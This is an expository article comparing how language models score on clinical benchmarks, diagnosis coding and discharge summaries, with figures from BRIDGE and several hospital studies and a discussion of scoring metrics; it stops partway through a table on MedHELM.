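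Examples do little to reduce mistakes of that second kind. Six examples raised Llama 3.3's best F1 on rare disease diagnoses from 0.54 to 0.73, but 14 examples brought small or inconsistent gains on symptoms and other findings, which often appear far from their dates in the text. With ten examples, Qwen2.5 found more of the correct dates in the crowded i2b2 summaries but also returned more wrong ones, and its best F1 stayed at 0.40.

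## Assigning diagnosis codes

After Mrs Adler goes home, a hospital coder works out which conditions in her record mattered to her care and assigns each a standard code. The codes are used in billing and help researchers track diseases.

Coding is technically a classification task, since the model picks from a published list, but the best zero-shot average on coding in BRIDGE is below 10. Models do much better when a search tool first narrows the list to a few candidates, so a short list seems to matter more than a fixed answer format. A short list may still not be enough if the model must also decide how many answers to give.

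### How a coder gets to J18.9

ICD-10, the international disease list, has 22 chapters. Pneumonia is in Chapter X, diseases of the respiratory system. Within that chapter, J18 covers pneumonia with no identified cause, and J18.9 is the code for a case with no further detail. BRIDGE calls J18 a block and J18.9 a sub-block. (Officially J18 is a category, and a block is a range such as J09–J18.)

ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes, and American hospitals use a separate system, ICD-10-PCS, for procedures. According to *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the coder looks up a condition in an alphabetical index, checks the code in the full list, applies the rules for the code's chapter and leaves out conditions that did not affect the patient's care. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) describes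 this work as slow, error-prone and dependent on specialist training, which is why hospitals would like to automate it.

In an American hospital, Mrs Adler's record would probably include the codes J18.9 for pneumonia, L27.0 for a rash caused by a drug and T36.0X5A for an adverse effect of penicillin. The rash takes two codes because the rules require one for the reaction and one for the drug. The coder leaves out fever and breathlessness because they are symptoms of the pneumonia. A model that also coded these symptoms would get her record wrong, even if each code matched a condition in her notes.

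### The same radiology reports at four levels of detail

Four of BRIDGE's tasks use CARES, a set of 3,219 Spanish radiology reports. Four experienced radiologists gave each report one or more ICD-10 codes, about two on average. In one task, models identify the part of the body a report concerns. In the other three, they identify its ICD-10 chapters, blocks and sub-blocks. Each task has 966 test reports, and the average length is the same in all four, so the tasks evidently use the same reports, and differences in the text can't explain the differences in scores.

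These are the zero-shot accuracies from the leaderboard run by Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital:

| Level | Labels | Listed in the prompt? | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the body | 4, one answer | Yes | 95.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
| Chapter | 22, several answers allowed | Yes, with descriptions | 12.1 | 20.1 | 12.9 |
| Block | 156 in the data, several answers allowed | No | 7.3 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
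| Sub-block | 223 in the data, several answers allowed | No | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Scores fall as the labels get finer, but not in proportion to the number of labels. By far the largest drop, between 71 and 83 points, comes in moving from area to chapter, which only increases the number of labels from four to 22. The prompt describes every chapter, so the models don't need to have memorised them.

Part of that drop has little to do with the length of the list. The area is often obvious from the type of scan, and Wu and colleagues took the area labels from each report's source and type. The chapter task also allows several answers, as a differential diagnosis does, so the 22 chapters can be combined in about 4.2 million ways, and in 1,793 ways even if a report can have at most three.

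The model also has to guess which findings the radiologist coded. Suppose a lower-back scan shows a slipped disc (Chapter XIII) and, incidentally, a harmless kidney cyst (Chapter XIV). The prompt asks for the conditions mentioned in the report, so a model that follows it will give both chapters. If the radiologist coded only the disc, that answer is scored as wrong. *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) notes that CARES has no annotation guidelines and no analysis of consistency, so we don't know how often a second radiologist would have chosen the same codes.

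Some models assign chapters more accurately when asked for an analysis before the answer. On the *BRIDGE-OPEN Leaderboard* (2025), which covers the benchmark's freely available datasets, this raised GPT-4o's chapter score from 12.1 to 20.3 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 2.0 to 15.5. GPT-4o's sub-block score rose only from 1.1 to 2.3. Reasoning can help a model identify which of the listed chapters apply, but it can't supply a code the model hasn't learned.

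The last step, from block to sub-block, is also revealing. The number of labels in the data rises by less than half, yet the three models' scores fall to between a fifth and an eighth of what they were. The models didn't know which codes the radiologists had used, and a block can have up to ten sub-blocks, so they were really choosing from a much longer list than 223. (The prompt gives I00.0 as an example of a sub-block, and that code doesn't exist.)

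### Credit for a partly correct list

Wu and colleagues score all four CARES tasks by accuracy. The standard accuracy function in the software library they used counts a list as correct only if the whole list is right, the same rule used for the failure rates in the MSD teaching cases. If they applied this function to the lists of chapters, a partly correct list earned no credit.

Two other BRIDGE tasks suggest how much the choice of metric matters. Both use Cantemist, a collection of Spanish cancer cases with a code for each type of tumour, and their test documents are almost identical. The first task asks for a list of the codes in the whole document and uses accuracy. The second asks for every mention of a tumour with its code and uses F1, which gives credit for each correct pair. GPT-4o scores 1.0 on the first task and 10.1 on the second, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 1.7 and 13.7, even though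 the second should be harder because the model also has to copy the right words.

Exact matching could also explain the steep fall in scores from block to sub-block. If a report has two codes and a model that identifies both blocks gets each final digit right 40% of the time, it will get both digits right only 16% of the time (0.4<sup>2</sup>), which alone would cut its score to about a sixth.

Partial credit doesn't make coding scores good, though. CodiEsp contains 1,000 Spanish case reports that professional coders labelled with 3,427 different codes. BRIDGE asks models to find each diagnosis and give its ICD-10-CM code, and separately to find each procedure and give its ICD-10-PCS code:

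| F1, from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 16.4 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| Procedures | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Procedure codes are probably harder to remember because they have seven characters, each recording a separate detail, such as the body part or the surgical approach. But the scores also reflect errors in finding the condition and copying its exact words, so a model can lose points even when its code is correct.

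### Writing codes from memory

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could supply the correct diagnosis or procedure code when given its description, without having to read patient records. The study used more than 27,000 codes from a year of care at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. Becker's Hospital Review, in an article of the same title, reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama-2-70B all had accuracies below 50%.

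Mount Sinai cautioned that the task was artificial and that models could do worse in real work. They could also do better, because a hospital has no reason to make a model work from memory. Someone with no medical knowledge could get nearly all these codes right by looking them up in the code book. The study therefore showed that models of that period remembered codes poorly, but it provided little evidence about whether they could identify the right diagnosis.

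Newer systems still have this problem. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) tested one that could ask a simulated clinician, who knew the correct diagnoses, about anything missing from a note. Even with no limit on questions, it reached an F1 of only 44 on one set of synthetic notes, partly because it wrote codes that were close but wrong. A simpler system that looked up codes in an index of descriptions scored higher on those notes, which stated the diagnoses explicitly.

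The paper's example of a close but wrong code is M54.50, where the reference has M54.5, low back pain. Marking this wrong may be unfair, because the American code book split M54.5 into more specific codes in October 2021, and M54.50 is now the valid code for low back pain with no further detail. A hospital would need to make sure its model, code book and reference codes all come from the same year.

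### Searching the code book

With a search tool, a model can choose a code from a short list instead of recalling it from memory. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. A search engine searched 73,563 labelled concepts for similar wording, and the model picked a code from the results. Of 33 models, 28 had an F1 score above 0.8, and ten of those were above 0.85.

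This is much better than the results of Soroush and colleagues, whose models also started from short descriptions. Search probably explains a good part of the improvement, but many of the models were also newer, and the codes came from a much smaller system for primary care.

Whole discharge summaries are harder, because the model must also decide what to search for. Yock and colleagues compared several approaches on 150 summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, using the codes that professional coders had chosen as the reference. They grouped the codes by how often each appeared in the training records of PLM-ICD, a conventional classifier. Rare codes appeared at most 100 times and common ones more than 1,000 times.

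| F1 | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to search the code book | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the CodeSeeker workflow | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Claude could choose from the same 70,000 or so codes in every column, but from memory it scored almost three times as high on common codes as on rare ones. The length of the list therefore matters less than how well the model has learned the labels. Letting Claude search freely nearly doubled its score on rare codes but added only 0.08 on common ones.

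*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) introduced CodeSeeker, a workflow modelled on the official guidelines for human coders. It takes the model through four fixed steps: analysing the note, locating candidate codes, assigning codes and verifying them. With Claude, it had by far the best score on rare codes. With GPT-5.2, it scored only 0.34, about the same as GPT-5.2 searching freely, so a hospital can't assume the workflow will help every model equally.

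The workflow almost completely failed on injuries and their causes. If a man trips on a rug at home and breaks his hip, the coder may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. On a separate set of 153 summaries with such codes, CodeSeeker with Claude scored between 0.01 and 0.03. Claude searching freely scored between 0.28 and 0.36, and PLM-ICD, which doesn't consult the code book, scored between 0.26 and 0.44. When the freely searching models missed such a code, it usually hadn't appeared in their search results. The rules may require a code for the place even when the note doesn't draw attention to it. Mrs Adler's penicillin code is in one of the two chapters where these failures occurred.

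After finding candidate codes, a model must choose which ones to submit. In each run, the models that searched freely found 63,000 to 178,000 candidates and submitted fewer than 4% of them. Only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes were right. Yock and colleagues conclude that selecting codes is harder than verifying them. A valid code, such as the one for Mrs Adler's fever, may still not belong on the bill.

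Some of the apparent errors may be due to the reference, which includes conditions that the discharge summary doesn't mention. Yock and colleagues also have no score for a second coder working from the same summaries, so we can't say how far 0.6 is from professional performance.

A hospital could instead train a model on coded examples. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), training Llama 3 70B on coded synthetic notes raised its F1 for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70. The trained model scored 0.86 for the broad category alone. That gap of about 16 points is much smaller than the one on CARES, where the models had no training on the codes. The test notes were also synthetic, so both scores would probably be lower on real notes.

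### A short list with one right answer

The fixed format can't be what makes classification easy. A diagnosis code such as J18.9 has as rigid a format as a triage level, and de Almeida and colleagues found that most models returned valid codes in the requested format. The models in BRIDGE failed mostly by giving wrong codes in the right format.

A short, well-described list helps much more, because the model can compare the options instead of remembering them. But the chapter task in CARES has such a list, and the top 16 models on the leaderboard all score 25 or lower on it. The same models all score at least 85 on the area task, which has a short list and exactly one right answer.

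Having only one right answer may therefore matter as much as having a short list, though the area task is also medically easier. Wu and colleagues could separate these explanations using their existing data, by testing only the reports that belong to a single chapter and telling the model to choose one. If scores rose to around 90, the main difficulty would be deciding how many chapters to give. If they stayed near 20, the models would have trouble matching conditions to chapters, even when given the descriptions.

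## Discharge summaries by models and by physicians

A discharge summary, unlike diagnosis coding, has no fixed list of answers. Two good doctors could write quite different accounts of the same hospital stay, so researchers usually ask other doctors to rate each summary without telling them whether a doctor or a model wrote it.

By this standard, models already write summaries about as well as physicians do, and in two studies from late 2026 they did better. This is partly because physicians' summaries are often poor. Models still make many mistakes, and important omissions seem harder to fix than factual errors.

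### Choosing what to include

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a discharge summary as a report of the hospital stay that includes test results, diagnoses, management and follow-up. Mrs Adler's general practitioner will read hers to find out what changed and what to do next. The coder will also read it, and if Mrs Adler returns to the emergency department in a month, the doctor there may read it first.

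To write a discharge summary, a doctor has to collect facts from a record that is about 80% free text. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* notes that the doctor can't just copy the daily notes forward and has to review the whole record. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports that junior staff do most of this writing and that the quality varies. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, cite research in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days, though wards that fail to write summaries may well have other problems that affect readmission.

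Choosing what matters is the hard part, because the amount of text about a fact is a poor guide to its importance. Mrs Adler's record might contain forty mentions of her oxygen level and one of her rash, but her general practitioner has more need to know about the rash. Notes also go out of date. Her admission note might list heart failure as a possibility and five days of amoxicillin as the plan. Both were sensible when written, but repeating them in the summary would mislead its readers.

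Clinicians don't always agree on what belongs in a summary either. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a program that searches for omissions in model-written accounts of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed the program's ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 accounts. At least one of them considered 141 of the 250 candidates clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those, about half.

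Even so, 24 of the 25 accounts had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Reviewers who search this thoroughly might find an omission in almost any summary, including one by a good doctor, so an omission rate is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the review was.

### 292 pairs of summaries in Groningen

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with physicians on the same patients at a Dutch university hospital. A tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sent each patient's notes to the model in chronological order. The model wrote the hospital course, the part of the summary that describes what happened during the stay, and nobody edited its text.

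Eight clinicians, half of them junior, rated 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, with two clinicians rating each pair. They did not know which summary came from the model. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, then said whether they would trust it in routine care.

| | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Median correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
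| Median conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Median total, out of 15 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Both raters trusted it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| One rater trusted it | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Neither rater trusted it | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mean length | 124 words | 204 words |

The differences in completeness and conciseness were statistically significant, but those in correctness and total score were not. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the model's summaries were comparable in quality to the physicians'.

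The equal totals don't show that the summaries are equally safe, because a point for brevity counts as much as a point for completeness. Suppose a physician's summary of Mrs Adler's stay includes the rash but is wordy, and scores 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. A model's summary that is concise but omits the rash could score 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. Only the physician's summary would keep her general practitioner from prescribing amoxicillin again.

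Medians also don't show the worst summaries, which should worry a hospital most. Counting each rater's verdict separately, the raters withheld trust from the model's summaries 52 times out of 584, four times as often as from the physicians' (13 times). Some of the difference could be a reaction to style, since Mehri and colleagues mention earlier work by their group in which clinicians could usually tell which summaries a model had written.

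But some of the gaps were real. Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, nine the management plan, seven some of the diagnostic tests and five the diagnosis. The tool received laboratory results and scans only when a note mentioned them, so it may never have had some of the missing information.

The correctness scores are weaker evidence because the raters did not have the patients' records. They reported no hallucinations, but if the model had blamed Mrs Adler's rash on ibuprofen, they would have had no reason to doubt it unless the physician's summary named amoxicillin. Mehri and colleagues reply, correctly, that general practitioners also read summaries without the full record, but this means that general practitioners would miss the same errors.

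The sample may also have favoured the physicians, because doctors who finish their letters promptly may write better ones. Only 300 of the 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week in April 2025 had a finished physician's letter, and the team could not check whether these 300 were typical.

### Sign-off by doctors in London

A larger British study found a clear advantage for the model (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026). According to Yesil (*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, 2026), the summaries covered 1,294 admissions to five London hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023. GPT-4o mini wrote 645 of the summaries from patients' records, and for the other 649 admissions the researchers used the summary a clinician had written at the time.

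Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged whether each summary was fit for sign-off, again without knowing who had written it. They also rated its accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone and potential for harm. Unlike the Dutch raters, they could compare the summary with the full record.

The main endpoint was whether a doctor would sign off the summary with minor or no edits. The model easily passed the test for noninferiority, which means its summaries were not worse than physicians' by more than a margin set in advance.

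| | Model | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for sign-off with minor or no edits | 92% | 70% |
| Potential-harm score of 3 or more, for missing or incorrect information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Potential-harm score of 3 or more, for requested actions and plans | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The model also led on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, by 19 to 29 percentage points after adjustment.

Doctors would have signed off 92% of the model's summaries with little or no editing, yet 26.2% had a potential-harm score of at least 3. These percentages add up to 118.2%, so at least 18% of the summaries must have been in both groups. The overlap makes sense if a small edit, such as changing "amoxicillin" to "doxycycline", can remove a serious danger. But a doctor has to notice the wrong word first, and Imperial College London stresses that clinicians must review the drafts because they sometimes contain incorrect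 information.

The clinicians' figures are rather alarming, since the hospitals had used these summaries. The comparison is fair for deciding whether a hospital should use the tool, but less fair as a test of ability, because the clinicians were writing between other duties.

The model's summaries were more complete than the clinicians' in London but less complete in Groningen. A better model can't explain London's result, because London used GPT-4o mini, the weaker of the two. The prompt may explain it. Clinicians helped design the one in London, and Imperial's researchers had earlier developed a template-based system on 52 hospital stays. Groningen used the software company's general prompt for every department. The raters' access to the record probably matters too, since it would have shown them what the clinicians had left out. The London clinicians may also have written worse summaries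 than the Dutch clinicians.

The London patients had a median age of 46, and half stayed three days or less, so the results may not hold for an 80-year-old who spends six weeks in intensive care.

### Long stays at Stony Brook

Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York had GPT-5.2 summarise 60 longer hospital stays and asked physicians to compare the results with summaries written by doctors (Spangler, 2026, *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*). The physicians preferred the model's version 95% of the time. They found it easier to understand, to explain to patients and families, and to use for follow-up care.

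The reviewers also found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the model's summaries. An earlier Stony Brook study, *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models* (2024), had found GPT-4o better than physicians on readability but only comparable on completeness. The newer model may be better at the task. Models may also have an advantage on long stays, since reading weeks of notes can take a doctor hours.

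However, the reviewers found no significant difference in how much harm the errors could do or how likely that harm was, so a 95% preference is compatible with roughly equal safety. With only 60 cases, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in harm in either direction. Readability still matters, because a general practitioner may overlook a rash mentioned on page four of a rambling summary.

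Daniel Morgan, a professor of medicine who did not take part, told Spangler that the model would replace administrative tasks that doctors "don't do all that well".

### Errors in 100 emergency summaries

Williams and colleagues tested older models but described the errors in much more detail. They randomly chose 100 adults sent home from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between 2012 and 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo each summarised the emergency doctor's note for every patient, which was typically about 800 words long. The models were instructed not to add anything that wasn't in the note.

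Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note for three kinds of error. An inaccuracy contradicts the note. A hallucination is a statement that the note doesn't support and whose correct version isn't in the note either. An omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out.

| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
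| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |
| No errors | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 produced far fewer inaccuracies than GPT-3.5-turbo and a third fewer hallucinations. It made only slightly fewer omissions, even though its summaries were much shorter, with a median of 235 words against about 370. Still, the comparison suggests that a better model isn't automatically better at selecting what matters.

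GPT-4's omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of summaries had one, followed by the history of the complaint, with 10%. Reviewers noted that summaries had left out a heart murmur, a cut and, more worryingly, concern about a paracetamol overdose.

Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues categorised for GPT-4, 27 were in the plan for what should happen after the visit. The model invented appointments with specialists, advice on when to return and instructions to keep taking medication. Emergency summaries usually end with such advice, so the model probably added it even when the note had none. Invented advice to come back if symptoms get worse is harmless, but a patient could wait weeks for a rheumatology appointment that nobody had booked.

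Another 15 hallucinations occurred because software had removed parts of the notes to protect patients' identities. The removed text sometimes included medical details, and GPT-4 filled some of the gaps with guesses such as "headache". A hospital using its own unredacted notes would not have this problem. Without those 15 errors, the share of summaries with a hallucination would be between 27% and 42%, depending on how many of the affected summaries also contained other hallucinations.

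The 42% is therefore out of date and somewhat inflated. It also has no human comparison, since the residents did not check summaries by physicians. A later UCSF study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), compared the two using 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Mehri and colleagues describe GPT-4's summaries as comparable to physicians' in accuracy and quality, and more concise.

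### Grading errors by possible harm

An emergency physician graded each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The errors averaged 0.57 overall, with hallucinations lowest at 0.42, followed by omissions at 0.67 and inaccuracies at 0.70.

An average like this could hide a serious problem. If eight errors in a hundred could kill a patient and the rest were harmless, the mean would be 0.56. Here the individual scores are more reassuring, because only three errors scored 4 or more:

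- The summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The model had been guessing at a removed passage. The physician scored this 6.
- The summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response. This scored 4.
- The summary left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye. This also scored 4.

Excluding the stroke error, which the redaction caused, there were two errors per 100 patients that could cause lasting harm. That is a low rate for a draft that a doctor will check, but a busy emergency department could send home 100 patients in a day. One physician graded all the errors after the main analysis, and a second might have scored some of them quite differently.

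Williams and colleagues graded harm once, for a fixed prompt. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, propose grading harm as part of developing the system. Their framework includes ways to classify errors, compare successive versions of the system, and assess the harm that its errors could cause.

The difference matters when a developer has to choose between two prompts. Suppose that, per 100 summaries, one produces ten needless reminders to "return if you feel worse" and the other produces two false statements that a patient has no drug allergies. A hospital should prefer the first, even though its hallucination rate is higher.

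Few researchers assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Hallucination rates in the review ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Differences between the models can't fully explain such a wide range. Part of it may come from what researchers count, since an error rate per sentence will be much lower than a rate per summary. Rare errors add up over many sentences, as they do over a patient's many notes. If 1.5% of sentences contain an invented fact, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries could contain at least one. A hospital comparing two products would need to check that both suppliers used the same unit.

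### Facts that are not in the notes

Comparing a summary with the notes works reasonably well when a model wrote the summary, because the model has no other information about the patient, but it works badly when a doctor did. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers split physicians' summaries into 33,522 separate facts and looked for support for each one in the earlier record. They could identify support for only 18.8% of them.

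Physicians presumably drew the other 81.2% from conversations with the patient, decisions made on the last day and conclusions that nobody had written down. If Mrs Adler's doctor decides on the morning she leaves that she needs another chest X-ray in six weeks, the summary may be the first place this appears. In that case, no model that drafts the summary from the notes could include it. The hospital could get a more complete draft by having the doctor record the plan first, or by having the model prompt the doctor for it.

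(The missing support also makes physicians' summaries an awkward reference for word-overlap scores such as ROUGE.)

About 64% and 65% of the facts in two models' summaries had identified support. The remaining third or so is more worrying than the physicians' 81.2%, because the models had no conversations with the patient to draw on. Some of those facts may be reasonable inferences, and the search may have missed the support for others, but the share is large enough to warrant a check by hand.

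### Physicians' own errors

*Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of studies in which physicians' reports were often incomplete or late, or did not give the next clinician a usable plan.

In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) drew up 46 questions about what a discharge summary should contain and had eleven language models use them to check 50 existing summaries from the MIMIC-IV database. The models' average completeness ratings ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%. These figures are rough, because even the best model agreed only moderately with clinicians (kappa about 0.5). But if the highest average is close to correct, about a quarter of the expected content was missing or unclear.

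Physicians also write things that aren't true. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers compared one-line patient summaries by physicians and by a model, and explained their preferences. One chose the model's summary because it did not have an "invented" medical history. Another rejected the physician's because it listed the patient as on oxygen when she wasn't. In a third case, both summaries reported a blood clot in the brain that doctors had initially suspected but the final scan did not seem to show. This is the same kind of mistake as keeping heart failure in Mrs Adler's summary after tests have ruled it out.

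These comments are only examples, and physicians do better in some comparisons. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* covers the notes emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to a hospital ward. Physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the model's scored 4.52 and 4.06. Emergency doctors write these notes about patients they have just treated, so they have less to look up and are less likely to forget details.

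The London study is the best evidence on whether models' or physicians' errors are more dangerous, because its raters had the record and scored both kinds of summary for harm in the same way. The model did much better, at least for short stays. A hospital whose doctors write unusually careful summaries, as the Groningen doctors may have done, should expect a smaller advantage from using a model, or none.

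Some mistakes by models and physicians are also easier to catch than others. The doctor who discharged Mrs Adler would probably spot an invented appointment, but nothing in a draft that left out the rash would remind her of it. Editing may also remove useful facts. In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's help. Their unaided notes scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, and the model's unedited drafts scored 4.34. After the physicians edited the drafts, the score fell to 4.23.

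## Why classification scores higher

Doctors in London would have signed off 92% of GPT-4o mini's discharge summaries with little or no editing. But on the BRIDGE benchmark, the stronger GPT-4o scores only 33.5 for summarisation, against 69.2 for classification. These two scores are on different scales, so they don't show that GPT-4o is twice as good at classification.

Classification scores higher partly because it is easier and partly because accuracy is a more generous measure than ROUGE and F1. When free text is graded by a panel of models rather than by ROUGE, the gap between classification and summarisation disappears and even reverses. Extraction still looks harder than classification after allowing for the scoring, but probably by much less than the 40-point gap between GPT-4o's scores for classification and event extraction suggests.

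### Reasons a task could be easier

A short list of answers helps when a model would otherwise give the wrong level of detail. In the abdominal pain cases, Meditron lost marks for answering "gallstones", which BRIDGE's list of four diagnoses doesn't include. But choosing from a list can still be hard. In Thessaloniki, none of the seven models matched the doctors' choice among five levels of urgency more than 60% of the time.

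Classification also tends to require fewer decisions per answer, and errors compound when an answer has many parts. In Guellil and colleagues' work on elderly patients, F1 fell sharply when a model had to find and categorise each adverse event instead of identifying broad types of event anywhere in a discharge summary. Triage again fits this explanation less well, because a single urgency level can depend on half a dozen facts.

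Unstated conventions also make extraction harder. In the French hospital reports, solved examples helped a Mistral model find dates, apparently mostly by showing it what the annotators wanted. Classification can involve unstated conventions as well. In the Spanish radiology reports, a model had to guess which findings the radiologist had considered worth coding, even when the prompt listed every chapter.

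Finally, a classifier doesn't have to choose what to include. GPT-4's emergency summaries often left out something relevant, and models that searched the code book struggled to decide which codes belonged on the bill. But people find this hard too. The London raters judged the model's summaries more complete than the clinicians', so having to select content doesn't necessarily put models at a disadvantage.

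Of these explanations, the number of decisions has the best support, because Guellil and colleagues used F1 for both tasks. List length alone has the weakest support.

### Correcting accuracy for chance

A program that guesses at random between two equally common labels will be right half the time. Its accuracy is 0.50, although it has no skill. The usual correction, which is also the idea behind kappa, measures how far a model has got from guessing to perfection:

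corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If GPT-4o scored 69.2% on a balanced task with two labels, its corrected score would be (0.692 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.38. The correction is smaller when there are more labels:

| Equally common labels | Accuracy from guessing | 69.2% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Extraction scores have almost no such floor. A program that copied random words out of Mrs Adler's note would rarely pick "amoxicillin", label it as a drug and give the right attributes. ROUGE has a small floor, because any two English notes share words such as "the" and "patient".

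GPT-4o's F1 for entity recognition is 45.3, which is higher than its classification score corrected for guessing between two labels, but lower than the score corrected for four. BRIDGE's classification tasks range from yes-or-no questions to choices among many labels, and guessing works better when one label is very common, as in the mortality tasks. Wu and colleagues would therefore have to correct each task separately before averaging. Switching to micro F1, which they also calculate, wouldn't help, because it equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label, so guessing would earn the same score on both.

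### Answers in the wrong format

Models sometimes return an answer that the scoring script can't read. Wu and colleagues replace such an answer with a random permitted label in classification, inference, similarity and coding tasks with defined labels, and treat it as empty in all other tasks. An unreadable answer can therefore earn credit by chance in classification, but never in extraction or summarisation.

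Suppose an invented model gives a readable answer 60% of the time. On a task with two labels, 70% of its readable answers are right, so its accuracy is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

On an extraction task, the same model might have precision and recall of 0.70 on the notes it answers readably. The empty answers don't affect precision, but they cut recall to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so F1 falls to 0.53. The same formatting problem lowers the model's score by 8 points in classification and 17 in extraction.

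This matters for weak models such as Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, but it explains very little of GPT-4o's gap, since nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were readable.

### Two good summaries with a ROUGE score of 0.10

Suppose two doctors each write a ten-word summary of the clinic note about Mrs Adler's cough:

> Dry cough two weeks after starting ramipril, so ramipril stopped.

> Ramipril discontinued today because she developed a cough in March.

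Both summaries are accurate, and her general practitioner could learn what happened from either. The only words they share are "ramipril" and "cough", which appear in opposite orders. ROUGE-1 is therefore 2/10, ROUGE-2 is 0 and ROUGE-L is 1/10, for an average of 0.10. If one doctor's summary were the reference, the other's would score far below GPT-4o's average on BRIDGE.

Longer summaries would normally overlap more with the reference, partly because doctors use many of the same stock phrases. But a perfect ROUGE score still requires the same words in the same order. A more sensible ceiling is the score a second clinician's summary would get when compared with the first clinician's. Wu and colleagues don't report that score, so it is unclear whether 33.5 is close to the ceiling or well below it.

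Judging by their scores, the models may be fairly close to the highest summarisation score that differences in wording allow. The highest zero-shot summarisation score among the 95 models is 34.7, from Gemma-2-27B-it, a mid-sized model from June 2024 that scores only 38.2 on the whole benchmark. The three models with the best overall scores, and Gemma-4-31B from the newer leaderboard, all score within two points of that. We would expect scores this similar if differences in wording were limiting all the models, although the models could also share the same weaknesses.

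Wu and colleagues also calculated BLEU-4 and BERTScore for free text, but chose ROUGE as the main measure because all three showed similar trends and ROUGE separated the models more clearly. That is a good reason to use ROUGE to rank models on the same summaries, but it doesn't make 33.5 comparable with an accuracy of 69.2. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging different metrics may introduce inconsistencies, and point readers to the comparisons within each task type.

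### MedHELM's opposite order

If ROUGE lowers the free-text scores, a different grading method should raise them. MedHELM, Stanford's medical benchmark, provides a test of this. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine models on 37 sets of tasks, which the team grouped into five categories with the help of 29 clinicians.

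The researchers mostly score tasks with a fixed answer by exact match. For the 13 sets that require free text, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) each rate every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers average the nine ratings and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Range across nine models |
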